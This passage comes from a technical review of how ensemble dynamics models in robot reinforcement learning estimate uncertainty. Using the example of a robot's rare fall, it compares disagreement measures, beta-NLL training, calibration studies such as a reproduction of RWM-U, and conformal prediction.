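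A measure that compares whole distributions can detect this. One is the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence from the first section. Another, known as BALD, estimates how much information a new observation would give about the networks' weights. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, use this approximation for an ensemble of N members:

$$\text{BALD}=\frac{1}{2}\log(\text{total variance})-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma_i^2$$

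If all members predict the same mean and the same noise, the score is zero. If they predict the same mean but different noise, it is positive, because the logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms. For the robot, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | No fall in the record | One fall, typical split |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of means | 0.1 mm² | 0.6 mm² |
| Variance of means as a share of total variance | 0.1% | 0.06% |
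| Geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0005 | 0.7 |
| BALD | 0.001 | 0.3 |

The variance of means rises about sixfold but remains tiny, while the two whole-distribution measures rise by a factor of several hundred or more.

Both kinds of measure are in current use. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model for Cooperative Mixed* (2026) trains the members of a traffic model on different subsets of the data but scores epistemic uncertainty only by the dispersion of their means, which would largely miss the split. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) attributes genuine disagreement to independent bootstrap samples, but then merges the members into one Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance. For the robot, the merged Gaussian would have a mean of −0.8 mm and a standard deviation of 30 mm, and a planner could not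 use it to detect that two of the five members predict no unusual noise.

Other work keeps the members' distributions separate. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) measures disagreement using an existing divergence based on quadratic Rényi entropy, which, unlike Shannon entropy, has an exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the same divergence to recognise situations that a robot's model does not cover. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for this family of measures because, for an ensemble, the expected information from a new observation equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the members' predicted distributions.

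There is also a case for the variance of means. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), the appropriate uncertainty measure follows from the loss used to judge predictions. Squared error leads to a variance, and logarithmic losses lead to divergences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) builds a similar framework for regression that includes both. On this view, the variance of means is correctly low because the members agree about the average height change, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know how likely a fall is.

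However, a high divergence doesn't prove that the hazard is real, because a faulty height sensor that once recorded a drop of 1,000 mm would make the ensemble's models disagree in the same way.

### How quickly the split disappears

As the robot keeps walking and falling at the true rate, fewer and fewer samples lack a fall:

| Steps | Falls | Chance that a member's sample has no fall | Five-member ensembles that are split | Spread of the members' means |
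|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 89% | 1.0 mm |
| 2,000 | 2 | 14% | 52% | 0.7 mm |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 23% | 0.6 mm |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 0.5 mm |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.3 mm |

A larger ensemble preserves the signal for longer. With 20 members instead of five, 64% of ensembles would still be split after three falls. But even when every sample contains some falls, the divergence shrinks as more are observed, because the proportion of falls becomes more similar across samples. With five members, it drops from about 0.7 after one fall to about 0.01 after ten.

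*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that designers intend the ensemble members to converge where they have data. After 10,000 steps on the dry floor, the members have converged on the mean and variance of the height change, and therefore on a Gaussian that makes a fall practically impossible, even though the data include ten falls.

Without the bootstrap, the split never appears, because every member trains on the fall from the start. In the idealised case, all of them predict a mean of −1 mm and a variance of 1,099 mm². Many ensembles do omit the bootstrap. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* trained each network on the entire dataset, because neural networks usually improve with more data and a bootstrap sample leaves some examples out. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022)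 compared the two designs in simulations based on eight datasets, and the ordinary bootstrap had the larger prediction error on all eight, by 3% to almost 40%. Omitting the bootstrap therefore improves accuracy on typical steps but removes the clearest sign that a hazard has occurred once.

### Where real networks depart from these figures

The calculation treats every step on the dry floor as the same input and assumes that each member fits its sample exactly. Real states differ slightly from step to step, and a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on a fall in one state also changes the predictions for others. How far the change spreads depends on the network and its training.

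Suppose a member generalises from the fall only to the 100 most similar steps. For those steps, it predicts a mean of −10 mm and a standard deviation of 100 mm. The bootstrap then makes the members' means differ by about 10 mm, ten times as much as in the original calculation. Disagreement might then be noticeable, but only when the robot returns to a very similar state.

At the extreme, a large network can memorise the fall. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks with enough capacity to fit every training point exactly, including the noise. As the training errors approach zero, the likelihood loss pushes the predicted variance toward zero. An ensemble member that had memorised the fall would predict a drop of 1,000 mm at the recorded state with near certainty. A member whose training sample lacked the fall would predict an ordinary step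 there, so the disagreement would be very large at that one state and perhaps absent a few millimetres away.

*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) trains eight bootstrapped members whose predicted noise is the same for every state and action. In such a model, one fall in 10,000 steps adds about 100 mm² to the predicted variance of the height change everywhere, including on floors where the robot has never fallen. The members that trained on the fall would differ from the others in every state, so the differences would not show where the hazard is.

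### Why a badly predicted step loses influence on the mean

So far the fall has been random, but a rare fall can also have a cause that the model could learn. Suppose the robot falls whenever its foot lands on the edge of a tile, which happens once in 1,000 steps, and the recorded state includes the position of the foot. The correct prediction is then −1,000 mm at an edge and about 0 mm elsewhere. A network that has not yet learned this connection treats the fall as noise, and the likelihood loss can keep it from learning more.

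Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trace the problem to the gradient, which determines how strongly each example pulls on the network's weights. For the loss in the first section, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean μ, for an observed next state s′, is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial\mu}=\frac{2(\mu-s')}{\sigma^2}$$

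Ordinary squared error gives the same expression without the division by σ², so the likelihood loss weights each example by the inverse of its predicted variance. When the predicted variance on the dry floor rises from 100 to 1,099 mm², a given error shifts the mean about one-eleventh as much.

This works like a change in the training data. Suppose 10% of all steps are on the dry floor and the rest are on floors where the predicted variance is still 100 mm². In learning the mean, the dry floor now counts as if it made up 1% of the data, so the other floors have more influence on the network's shared weights.

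The effect also reinforces itself. If the network gives each input a variance equal to its squared error, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean becomes proportional to 1 divided by the error. An example with an error of 1,000 mm then produces a gradient one hundredth the size of that from an example with an error of 10 mm, whereas under a squared-error loss its gradient would be 100 times larger. Regions the network already predicts well get a growing share of its updates, and their predictions improve further.

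Seitzer and colleagues first showed this with a sine curve and almost no noise. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates, while one trained with the likelihood loss still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million. Early in training, the second network had settled on roughly the best straight line and increased its predicted variance to cover the errors. It then began to fit the curve from one end, where its predicted variance shrank and its gradients grew. For each point in the badly fitted region, the effective chance of being drawn for training fell from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. No optimiser setting brought the error below ten times the noise level.

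The same kind of network succeeded with squared error, and the points were spread evenly along the curve, so neither a lack of capacity nor rarity caused the failure. The likelihood loss can make common data behave like rare data, and data that are already rare have even less influence.

### The ignored points in two dynamics datasets

The same researchers then trained dynamics models for two tasks on data collected by reinforcement learning agents. In ObjectSlide, the model predicts how an object moves along a line when an agent acts on it. In Fetch-PickAndPlace, it predicts the three-dimensional motion of an object that a simulated robot arm handles.

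On ObjectSlide, the network trained with the likelihood loss predicted easy examples very accurately but predicted high noise for a long tail of difficult ones. The researchers found that these difficult examples were the most important to model correctly, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions. A model can therefore fit most steps well by learning how the object behaves when nothing much happens to it.

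On Fetch-PickAndPlace, the researchers tracked 2,000 training points and estimated how often the likelihood loss effectively sampled each one. They compared this with the errors of a network trained with squared error, which indicate how hard each point is to predict. The likelihood loss sampled difficult points far less often than their difficulty would justify, and some of them practically never.

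These datasets do not test rare hazards directly. Their difficult examples were learnable and numerous enough to form a visible tail, whereas the robot's record contains a single fall. The experiments do show that high predicted noise, usually interpreted as randomness in the outcome, can mean that a model has not learned an interaction.

### The beta-NLL remedy

Seitzer and colleagues propose a small change to the loss, which they call β-NLL (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood). It multiplies each example's loss by σ raised to the power 2β, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. During each update, training treats this factor as a constant, so the network cannot reduce the loss by manipulating it. The gradient with respect to the mean becomes

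$$\frac{2(\mu-s')}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}$$

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood loss, while β = 1 trains the mean exactly as squared error would and still lets the network learn a variance. For the robot's fall, the elevenfold reduction becomes 3.3-fold at β = 0.5 and disappears at β = 1.

The next table gives the test results for the best configuration of each method. Error is the root mean squared error (lower is better). Log-likelihood measures the whole predicted distribution (higher is better). The Student-t distribution resembles a Gaussian but gives extreme values more probability.

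| Training method | ObjectSlide error | ObjectSlide log-likelihood | Fetch error | Fetch log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss (β = 0) | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.3 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | – | 0.00103 | – |
| Student-t | 0.0155 | 11.30 | 0.00117 | 30.4 |

With β = 0.5, the error fell by two thirds on ObjectSlide and by about 40% on Fetch-PickAndPlace, and the log-likelihood improved too. The result also depended much less on network size and other settings. The Student-t model had the best log-likelihood on both tasks but a larger error than β-NLL.

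β-NLL helps when the fall has a learnable cause, such as the tile's edge. It does nothing for the random fall on the dry floor. All values of β have the same optimum, so a member that fits the record exactly still predicts −1 mm and 1,099 mm², and the Gaussian still puts the fall 30 standard deviations away. The remedy also requires a judgement that the data may not support. A high β gives full weight to examples that really are noisy, and a low β can neglect those that are merely difficult. Seitzer and colleagues say that the right choice depends on the task, although they recommend 0.5 as a starting point.

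### Follow-up work in 2026

Later results conflict on how serious the problem is. Jordahn and colleagues compared the likelihood loss, β-NLL and other methods on molecules, face photographs and tabular data, and generally did not see the optimisation failure. When they trained each network until its mean predictions stopped improving, all the methods reached similar average errors, with β-NLL slightly ahead on most targets. They suspect that earlier studies ended training too soon, at the point where the likelihood on held-out data was best.

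That explanation does not fit the sine experiment, in which 10 million updates were not enough, but it may hold for many practical datasets. Average error is a weak test for rare hazards, though, because it would hardly change if a network predicted 999 steps well and failed to predict the fall.

Jordahn and colleagues confirmed a different weakness, that the networks often shrank their predicted noise to almost zero on the training data. The networks still ranked inputs correctly by noise, and rescaling the variances on held-out data largely corrected their size. The researchers' own method learns the variance entirely from held-out data, and on one molecular task 200 examples were enough for it to beat the other methods. For a hazard like the robot's fall, 200 steps would be too few, because 82% of held-out sets that size would contain no fall. The predicted variance would then return to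 about 100 mm², unaffected by the one fall in the training record.

In *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) agree with Seitzer and colleagues. They study regression problems in which some target values are scarce, and argue that the likelihood loss gives the weakest learning signal to the examples that need the most correction. Their method, DUO, trains the mean and variance separately. It trains the mean with squared error, giving extra weight to examples with rare target values and high predicted noise, then holds the mean fixed while training the variance with the likelihood loss. It also organises the network's internal features.

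On estimating ages from photographs, DUO reduced the average error from 13.4 to 9.9 years for ages with fewer than 20 training examples. The error rose slightly for well-represented ages, from 6.7 to 7.0 years. The baseline used plain squared error, so the gain came from the extra weight and the feature training, and the comparison doesn't measure the harm that the likelihood loss does.

Giving a rare outcome extra weight distorts the model's predictions when that outcome is random. Counting the robot's fall 100 times in training would make the best mean prediction for every step on the dry floor a drop of 91 mm, which almost never happens. The state before a random fall contains no evidence of the fall, unlike a face, which shows visible evidence of its age.

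Jiang and colleagues tested the training losses with ensembles that predicted properties of atmospheric particles. They used the ensemble to choose which simulations to add to the training data. When they chose by the variance of means, the best model explained 72.1% of the variation with the likelihood loss. A moderate correction (β = 0.5) raised this slightly to 74.0%, while the full correction (β = 1) gave 71.2%.

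Their best result, 76.2%, came from a partly separated loss and a selection rule that lowers the score of inputs with high predicted noise. The rule saves effort where noise is irreducible. On the dry floor, however, the first fall would raise the predicted noise and make the algorithm less likely to collect more data there, even though only more data can show how often the robot falls.

### When noise is the right description

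If the fall on the dry floor is truly random, it is noise, and the ensemble's predicted mean and variance are correct. It is also appropriate for the likelihood loss to give noisy examples less weight. *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (2026) shows that inverse-variance weighting makes the most efficient use of the data when the variance is known or reliably estimated. For example, if half the readings of a quantity have a variance of 100 mm² and the other half have a variance of 1,099 mm², a weighted average needs less than a third as many readings as a plain average for the same precision. Seitzer and colleagues accept this argument for real noise and object only when the network treats examples that are hard to fit as noisy.

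In the random case, the Gaussian shape is at fault because it doesn't fit a record of 999 small changes, one drop of 1,000 mm and nothing in between. Zhou and colleagues defend the Gaussian because, among all distributions with a given mean and variance, it assumes the least about everything else. That would be a good reason if the engineer knew only the mean and variance, but the record contains more. Gaussian models trained with the log-likelihood are still common practice for learned dynamics, according to *From Data to Rewards* (2025).

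A distribution with heavier tails helps somewhat. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 10 mm gives a drop of at least 1,000 mm a probability of about 1 in a million, which is still a thousand times too low but much closer than the Gaussian's estimate.

A mixture of two Gaussians can match the record, with one component for ordinary steps and a second, with a weight of 0.1%, for falls. Its average loss, on the same scale as before, is about 5.6, compared with 8.0 for the single Gaussian. According to *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026), a method for training mixtures reduces to β-NLL with β = 1 when there is only one Gaussian.

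In an ensemble of mixtures, the members would disagree about the probability of a fall. For the typical split described earlier, they would give probabilities of 0%, 0%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.2%, which average 0.08%. A Bayesian reasoner with the uniform prior from the previous section would estimate 0.2% after one fall in 1,000 steps and would be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.47%. The ensemble's average is close to the true risk, but two members still give a fall zero probability. Training on so few examples is also delicate, because a component that covers a single fall can increase the likelihood without limit by shrinking its variance toward zero.

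After a single fall, the engineer cannot tell which remedy to use. The fall is equally consistent with a random event, which requires a second peak in the predicted distribution, and with a foot on the edge of a tile, which requires a better mean. After ten falls, the engineer could check whether the foot was at an edge each time, but by then only about 1 in 4,000 five-member ensembles would still include a member that had never trained on a fall.

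## How well does disagreement track the model's real errors?

With only one or two falls on record, researchers can't directly check whether disagreement warns of them, so they compare disagreement with prediction error over thousands of mostly ordinary steps. Disagreement can rank errors correctly, being larger where they are larger, but still greatly understate their size. A planner that picks the most predictable of several actions needs only the ranking, while an engineer deciding how many millimetres of clearance to leave also needs the size.

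### Measures of ranking and scale

An ensemble could have errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mm on five steps while its members' predictions have standard deviations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mm. The steps would rank in the same order by disagreement as by error, but every error would be ten times the disagreement.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the steps' ranks by disagreement match their ranks by error. It is +1 if the order is the same, as it is here, about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Pearson correlation, the ordinary linear kind, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Multiplying every disagreement by ten changes neither correlation.

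Coverage measures whether the predicted standard deviations match the scale of the errors. It is the fraction of errors that lie within a stated number of predicted standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian and the model is calibrated, 68% lie within one standard deviation ("one sigma") and 95% within two. In the example, coverage is 0% at both levels.

The error-to-spread ratio is the average absolute error divided by the average predicted standard deviation. It equals √(2/π), or about 0.80, for a calibrated Gaussian, and 10 in the example.

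### Early comparisons of ranking

Lu and colleagues compared several uncertainty scores on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The simulators are deterministic, so any difference between the predicted and the actual next state is the model's error.

In one experiment, they trained the ensemble on one dataset and measured its errors on data that other policies had collected. In the other, they trained policies inside the model with no penalty for uncertainty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They replayed those policies' steps in the simulator to see how the scores behave when a policy exploits the model. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the squared error.

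| Score | HalfCheetah, new data | Hopper, new data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

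Disagreement (first row) ranks errors fairly well, but less well on HalfCheetah once a policy exploits the model. Predicted noise, which is meant to measure randomness, ranks them almost as well, so a good rank correlation is weak evidence that disagreement separates ignorance from randomness.

The last two scores, which compare whole predicted distributions, barely rank errors in most columns. Lu and colleagues suspect that likelihoods are too sensitive and that the divergence, designed for much smaller datasets, fails on large ones. They advise against scores that depend heavily on the details of the members' Gaussians. Yet similar measures responded most strongly to the robot's single fall. So a score chosen because it correlates with everyday error may be poor at detecting a hazard that has occurred only once.

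Lu and colleagues also found that successful scores follow model error more closely than they follow distance from the training data, and can be low for states far from any the model has seen. A low score is appropriate where the model happens to extrapolate correctly.

### RWM-U and its reproduction

Li, Krause and Hutter's Robotic World Model (RWM) is a dynamics model of a four-legged robot. It is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Its successor, RWM-U, adds a five-member ensemble and subtracts the members' disagreement from the reward, so that a policy trained inside the model avoids regions where they differ.

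Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, quotes the RWM-U paper's claims that the learned variance "captures aleatoric uncertainty effectively" and that disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", which would make disagreement a measure of how far to trust the model. The second version of the RWM-U paper added that uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons". The paper supports the claim about prediction error with a plot but gives no correlation coefficient, and it does not claim calibrated intervals.

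Singh, an independent researcher, tested these claims on the released model and on versions rebuilt from the papers and the released code. Before any training, the rebuilt network gave exactly the same outputs and gradients as the original. The data consist of 10,000 time steps from an ANYmal D robot on flat ground, recorded 50 times a second in ten episodes of about 20 seconds. Singh treats the sample size as 20, the number of non-overlapping 400-step stretches the data yield.

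The column that should mark terminations is zero throughout, and all the episodes run to full length, so the dataset probably contains no falls.

RWM's main claim held up. Training the model on its own rollouts, instead of only on one-step predictions from true states, reduced the error over 368-step rollouts by a factor of 5.9 on episodes the models had not seen, with an advantage in all ten episodes. Conventional one-step training was slightly better at predicting a single step on short stretches. Singh's tests of RWM's preferred settings and architecture were too weak to settle much.

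### Good ranking, poor scale

On the released model, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was +0.90 over 100-step rollouts, the length the method uses to train policies. Part of this correlation could be trivial, because errors tend to grow over a rollout, so a simple step counter would also correlate with them. In Singh's check, however, disagreement ranked errors better than the step counter at every horizon from eight steps on. A linear correlation of 0.42 remained after controlling for both the stretch of data and the step number.

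Another alternative that needs no extra computation is the size of the model's predicted change, since fast movements are harder to forecast. In 100-step tests on 70 shorter stretches, disagreement's correlation with error was 0.28 higher than this measure's. In the planned linear test on full-length rollouts, disagreement's advantage was too small to confirm with 20 stretches.

The size of the disagreement was very different from the size of the model's real errors. The next table uses disagreement as the predicted standard deviation and averages over all steps up to the stated horizon.

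| Rollout length | Error-to-spread ratio | Coverage within one sigma | Coverage within two sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 8.3 | 16% | 30% |
| 8 steps | 15.1 | 10% | 20% |
| 32 steps | 22.6 | 7.0% | 14% |
| 100 steps | 33.4 | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| 368 steps | 34.4 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Calibrated Gaussian | 0.80 | 68% | 95% |

No single weight on the reward penalty can compensate for the ensemble's disagreement being too small, because the factor needed to restore one-sigma coverage rises from 6.6 at one step to 42 over 368 steps. However, Singh found that correcting each horizon separately did not change the order of the accumulated penalties. The miscalibration may therefore matter less to a policy that only compares rollouts than to an engineer who reads the disagreement as a distance.

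### What made the spread too small

Much of the growth with horizon comes from how Singh's tests roll out the ensemble. Following the released evaluation code, they average the members' predictions after each step and give every member that average as its next input. All members therefore start each step from the same state, so their spread reflects one step of disagreement however long the rollout has run.

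The five members with biases of 0, ±40 and ±80 mm per step show the effect. If the robot really moves as the +80 mm member predicts, the average prediction is wrong by 800 mm after ten steps. If each member had continued from its own predictions, as in TS∞, their standard deviation would be 566 mm, the same order of magnitude as the error. With the average as the shared input, the standard deviation is still 57 mm.

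When Singh rolled out the released model's members separately, which is not the released method, one-sigma coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh did not test the release's other procedure, used for training policies, in which a single member drives each simulated robot.

The architecture also limits how much the members can differ. They share a recurrent trunk, which processes the robot's history and contains 89% of each member's parameters, and each adds only a small output network of its own. If the trunk discards a warning sign, no member can use it.

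Singh compared this design with fully separate networks. Over 100 steps, separate networks reduced the error-to-spread ratio by a factor of 1.8 on held-out episodes, although they had 3.5 times as many parameters. Five separate networks, each rolled out on its own predictions, reached 60% one-sigma coverage, the closest to the nominal 68%. That figure comes from only four stretches of data, but it suggests that a design like PETS, with separate networks and TS∞, would avoid much of the problem.

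Part of the gap between spread and error remains at a single step, where no error has accumulated. In the released model, the mean squared error was 174 times what the spread implied, compared with 7.6 times in Singh's shared-trunk ensembles and 2.6 times in the separate networks. One possible reason is that all the members share an error, which disagreement cannot measure, as with the straight lines fitted to a robot that falls above a certain speed.

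### A loss that removes predicted noise

The predicted noise in RWM-U failed for a different reason. The released code does not train each member's mean μ and standard deviation σ with the Gaussian likelihood. Instead, it draws a random prediction from the member's Gaussian and penalises the squared difference from the real next state s′. Averaged over the random draws, this loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon-s')^2\right]=(\mu-s')^2+\sigma^2$$

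where ε is random with mean 0 and variance 1. Any noise increases the loss, so the best σ is zero however random the environment is. In the released model, the average error at one step was 1,827 times the predicted noise.

Li, Krause and Hutter interpreted the low noise estimates as a sign that the environment contains little randomness. Singh tested this interpretation on artificial data with known noise. The implemented loss gave noise estimates 22 times too small, while an unused likelihood option in the code gave nearly the right level. The low estimates don't affect RWM-U's reward penalty, which uses only disagreement.

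For a rare hazard, though, training with the sampled squared error removes most of the evidence. After one fall in 1,000 steps on the dry floor, the likelihood loss raises the predicted standard deviation from 10 to 33 mm. The sampled squared error would leave the standard deviation at zero and shift only the mean, by 1 mm. This fault may be uncommon, because only one of the 13 public code repositories that Singh inspected has an option to train the noise output with this loss, although ten use the same kind of output.

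### How far the reproduction generalises

All of Singh's evidence comes from one robot using one gait on flat ground, in a single dataset about 0.13% the size of the original method's training data. There is no record of which data the released model was trained on, so its results may come from episodes it was trained on. Singh did not train a policy, so could not measure how much harm the poor scale does in practice.

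The work also has a single author, but Singh recorded 34 of 35 decision rules in version control before the relevant data existed, and reported the results that went against expectation. The argument about the loss follows from algebra, so it does not depend on the dataset, but the exact ratios do and may be quite different for other ensembles.

### Correcting the scale after training

Recalibration uses held-out data to adjust a model's stated uncertainty without changing the model itself. If intervals labelled 90% contain only 70% of outcomes, the engineer widens them until they contain 90%. Malik and colleagues applied this to a dynamics model in reinforcement learning in 2019. Singh quotes their argument that "good uncertainties must be calibrated".

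Singh tried a simple version on RWM-U, multiplying the disagreement by a separate constant for each rollout length. He set the constants using nine episodes and tested them on the tenth. One-sigma coverage then came within ten percentage points of 68% at all six horizons tested, but two-sigma coverage remained too low. Over 100 steps it was 84%, compared with the expected 95%.

The remaining errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian, which a multiplier cannot correct because it changes only a distribution's width. This matters for hazards because they produce some of the largest errors. On episodes used neither to train the model nor to fit the multipliers, pooled one-sigma coverage over 100 steps was 67%, but only 72 of 180 individual checks came close enough to the target.

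### HopCast: learning from past errors

*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) estimates prediction error without using disagreement. One network predicts the next state, and a second finds similar situations in the record. A situation includes the starting state, the current predicted state and the number of steps so far. HopCast keeps 2,000 past errors in memory and draws 1,000 samples from those that best match the situation. It uses these samples to correct the prediction and to put an interval around it.

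They compared it with probabilistic ensembles on five simulated systems, including predator and prey populations, at three noise levels. For each method they checked nine intervals, from 10% to 90%, and summed the squared differences between stated and observed coverage. The right-hand column below shows the typical gap for one interval, calculated as the square root of one-ninth of the average total.

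| Method | Calibration error | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| HopCast | 0.046 | 7 points |
| Ensemble with trajectory sampling, as in PETS | 0.075 | 9 points |
| Ensemble that passes on the mean prediction | 0.21 | 15 points |
| Ensemble merged into one Gaussian at every step | 0.68 | 27 points |

The differences among the three ensemble methods are larger than the gap between HopCast and the best of them. This agrees with Singh's result that the way an ensemble passes predictions forward strongly affects its calibration. HopCast's advantage was also uneven. At the middle noise level on the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a model of a nerve cell's electrical activity, HopCast had a calibration error of 0.32, compared with 0.051 for trajectory sampling.

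Better calibration had little effect on control performance. When Shahid and Fleming replaced the ensemble in PETS with HopCast, the reward on half-cheetah was 7,170, compared with 7,100 in the original PETS results. Differences on the other three tasks were small. HopCast works only for rollouts that are no longer than those it trained on and use the same time interval.

These tests cannot show how either method handles rare hazards. The systems have smooth dynamics and Gaussian measurement noise, and the widest interval is 90%, so an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has almost no effect on the score. On the robot's dry floor, a memory of 2,000 randomly chosen steps would contain two falls on average, but would have a 14% chance of containing none.

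### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming that errors are Gaussian. In its basic form, an engineer sets aside calibration data, measures the model's error on each step and uses a high percentile of those errors as the radius of future prediction intervals. With 999 calibration steps and a target of 90%, the radius is the 900th smallest error. The error on a new step has at least a 90% probability of lying within that radius, provided the step comes from the same distribution as the calibration data.

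A planner easily breaks that condition, because it chooses different actions from those in the data. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect on a world model of a Franka robot arm. The model predicts compressed image features and has no ensemble. They sampled from 192 real transitions so that large arm movements, on which the model makes bigger errors, were more common at test time than during calibration. Under the strongest shift, intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 55.0%.

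Their correction gives each calibration example a weight:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{\text{probability of state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ in use}}{\text{their probability in the calibration data}}$$

A classifier can estimate this ratio by learning to distinguish states and actions in the two datasets, without using the outcomes. With estimated weights, coverage returned to 90.9%. The weights also reduced the effective number of calibration examples from 500 to 73, because a few examples received most of the weight.

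The ratio is finite only if the calibration data could have included the state and action. For the first step onto wet tiles, the denominator is zero, so the correction fails for hazards in completely unfamiliar states. The shift in the experiment was also artificial, and its pattern suited the classifier exactly, so a real change of policy would be harder to correct for.

*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a radius calibrated for one step quickly loses coverage in a rollout, where the model predicts from its own outputs. Calibrating each horizon separately fixes the coverage at each step, but not necessarily for the whole path. If each of five steps has a 10% chance of a miss, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 50%.

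Even a valid guarantee holds only on average. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies conformal prediction to errors in estimating the current state, and specifies that its guarantee holds over rollouts as a group, not for any particular state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) limits the fraction of time steps on which a world model's error exceeds the allowed radius. A rollout could satisfy that limit and still include a fall on one of the steps where the error exceeds the radius.

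The allowed miss rate is often large. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which calibrates error bounds for planning with latent world models, allows 10% on two tasks and 40% on a third. Even 10% is 100 times the robot's risk of falling. The calibration data came from the same expert rollouts used to train the models, which probably include few failures.

Raising the coverage to 99.9% requires at least 999 calibration steps, and with exactly 999 the radius is the largest error among them. On the dry floor, there is a 37% chance that none of those steps includes a fall, and the radius is then about 33 mm. Otherwise it is about 1,000 mm, and every prediction interval is wide enough to include a fall, even on a floor where the robot never falls. Scaling the radius by disagreement would make the interval narrowest where disagreement is lowest, which may be the floor with the rare falls.

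Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, divides disagreement by a conformal threshold, but describes the result as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. The ensemble members predict future reward, not the next state. In an ablation, removing the rescaling lowered the score on one Hopper task from 59.3 to 16.1, which suggests that the scale of disagreement can greatly affect a policy. This is weak evidence, because the ablation used a single random seed and the full method scored 101.6 on the same task in the main results.

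### Why average calibration can hide a rare hazard

If the robot falls on 1 step in 1,000, its overall coverage is

$$0.999\times\text{coverage on ordinary steps}+0.001\times\text{coverage on falls}$$

If falls make up 0.1% of transitions, missing all of them lowers a model's interval coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points. A model whose 95% intervals cover exactly 95% of ordinary steps and no falls has an overall coverage of 94.9%. An evaluator would need about 210,000 independent transitions to distinguish this from 95% by two standard errors.

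Rank correlation is just as insensitive. Suppose disagreement ranks 999 ordinary steps perfectly by error but is lowest on the step where the robot falls, which has the largest error in the dataset. The rank correlation is still 0.994. Linear correlation would drop to about 0.15 if disagreement were exactly proportional to error on the ordinary steps, but a faulty height-sensor reading could cause the same drop.

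A better test would measure coverage on the hazardous transitions alone, but it is hard to collect enough of them. When falls are independent and rare, the standard error of their estimated rate is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the number of falls observed. Reducing the standard error to 25% of the rate takes about 16 falls, or about 16,000 transitions if one in 1,000 is a fall. With 16 falls, the estimated coverage on falls could still have a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points.

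A robot that records 50 transitions a second collects 16,000 in about five minutes, but a robot that fell every 20 seconds would be useless. If it falls once an hour, that is one fall per 180,000 transitions, and observing 16 falls takes about 16 hours and 2.9 million transitions. Successive transitions are also closely related, so Singh counted 20 independent stretches of data instead of thousands of separate observations.

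None of these studies directly measures calibration on rare hazardous transitions. The RWM-U data probably contain no falls, Lu and colleagues' simulators are deterministic, and an event that occurs on average once in 1,000 transitions would have an 83% chance of not appearing among the 192 in Mittal and Gupta's experiment. Starting many simulated rollouts just before a fall could produce enough hazards for a direct test, but only of hazards that the simulator's designers included.

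## Why do members agree when they should not?

Singh found that the members' spread in RWM-U was far too small even for predictions one step ahead. One possible reason is ensemble collapse, in which members make nearly the same prediction where the data do not justify agreement. For example, five members trained without data from wet tiles have collapsed if they all predict a height change within 1 mm of zero on a wet tile. The same agreement about the average step on the dry floor is justified because a thousand recorded steps support it.

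Members can wrongly agree because they share layers, have the same data and architecture, are very large networks, or are all led by training to one answer. They can also share a flaw that none of them can correct. The remedy depends on the cause. Training separate networks removes shared layers, but those networks can still make the same mistake. Apart from Singh's work, the studies below used images, text, graphs or synthetic data, so their findings apply to dynamics models only if the same mechanisms operate there.

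### Shared layers and similar networks

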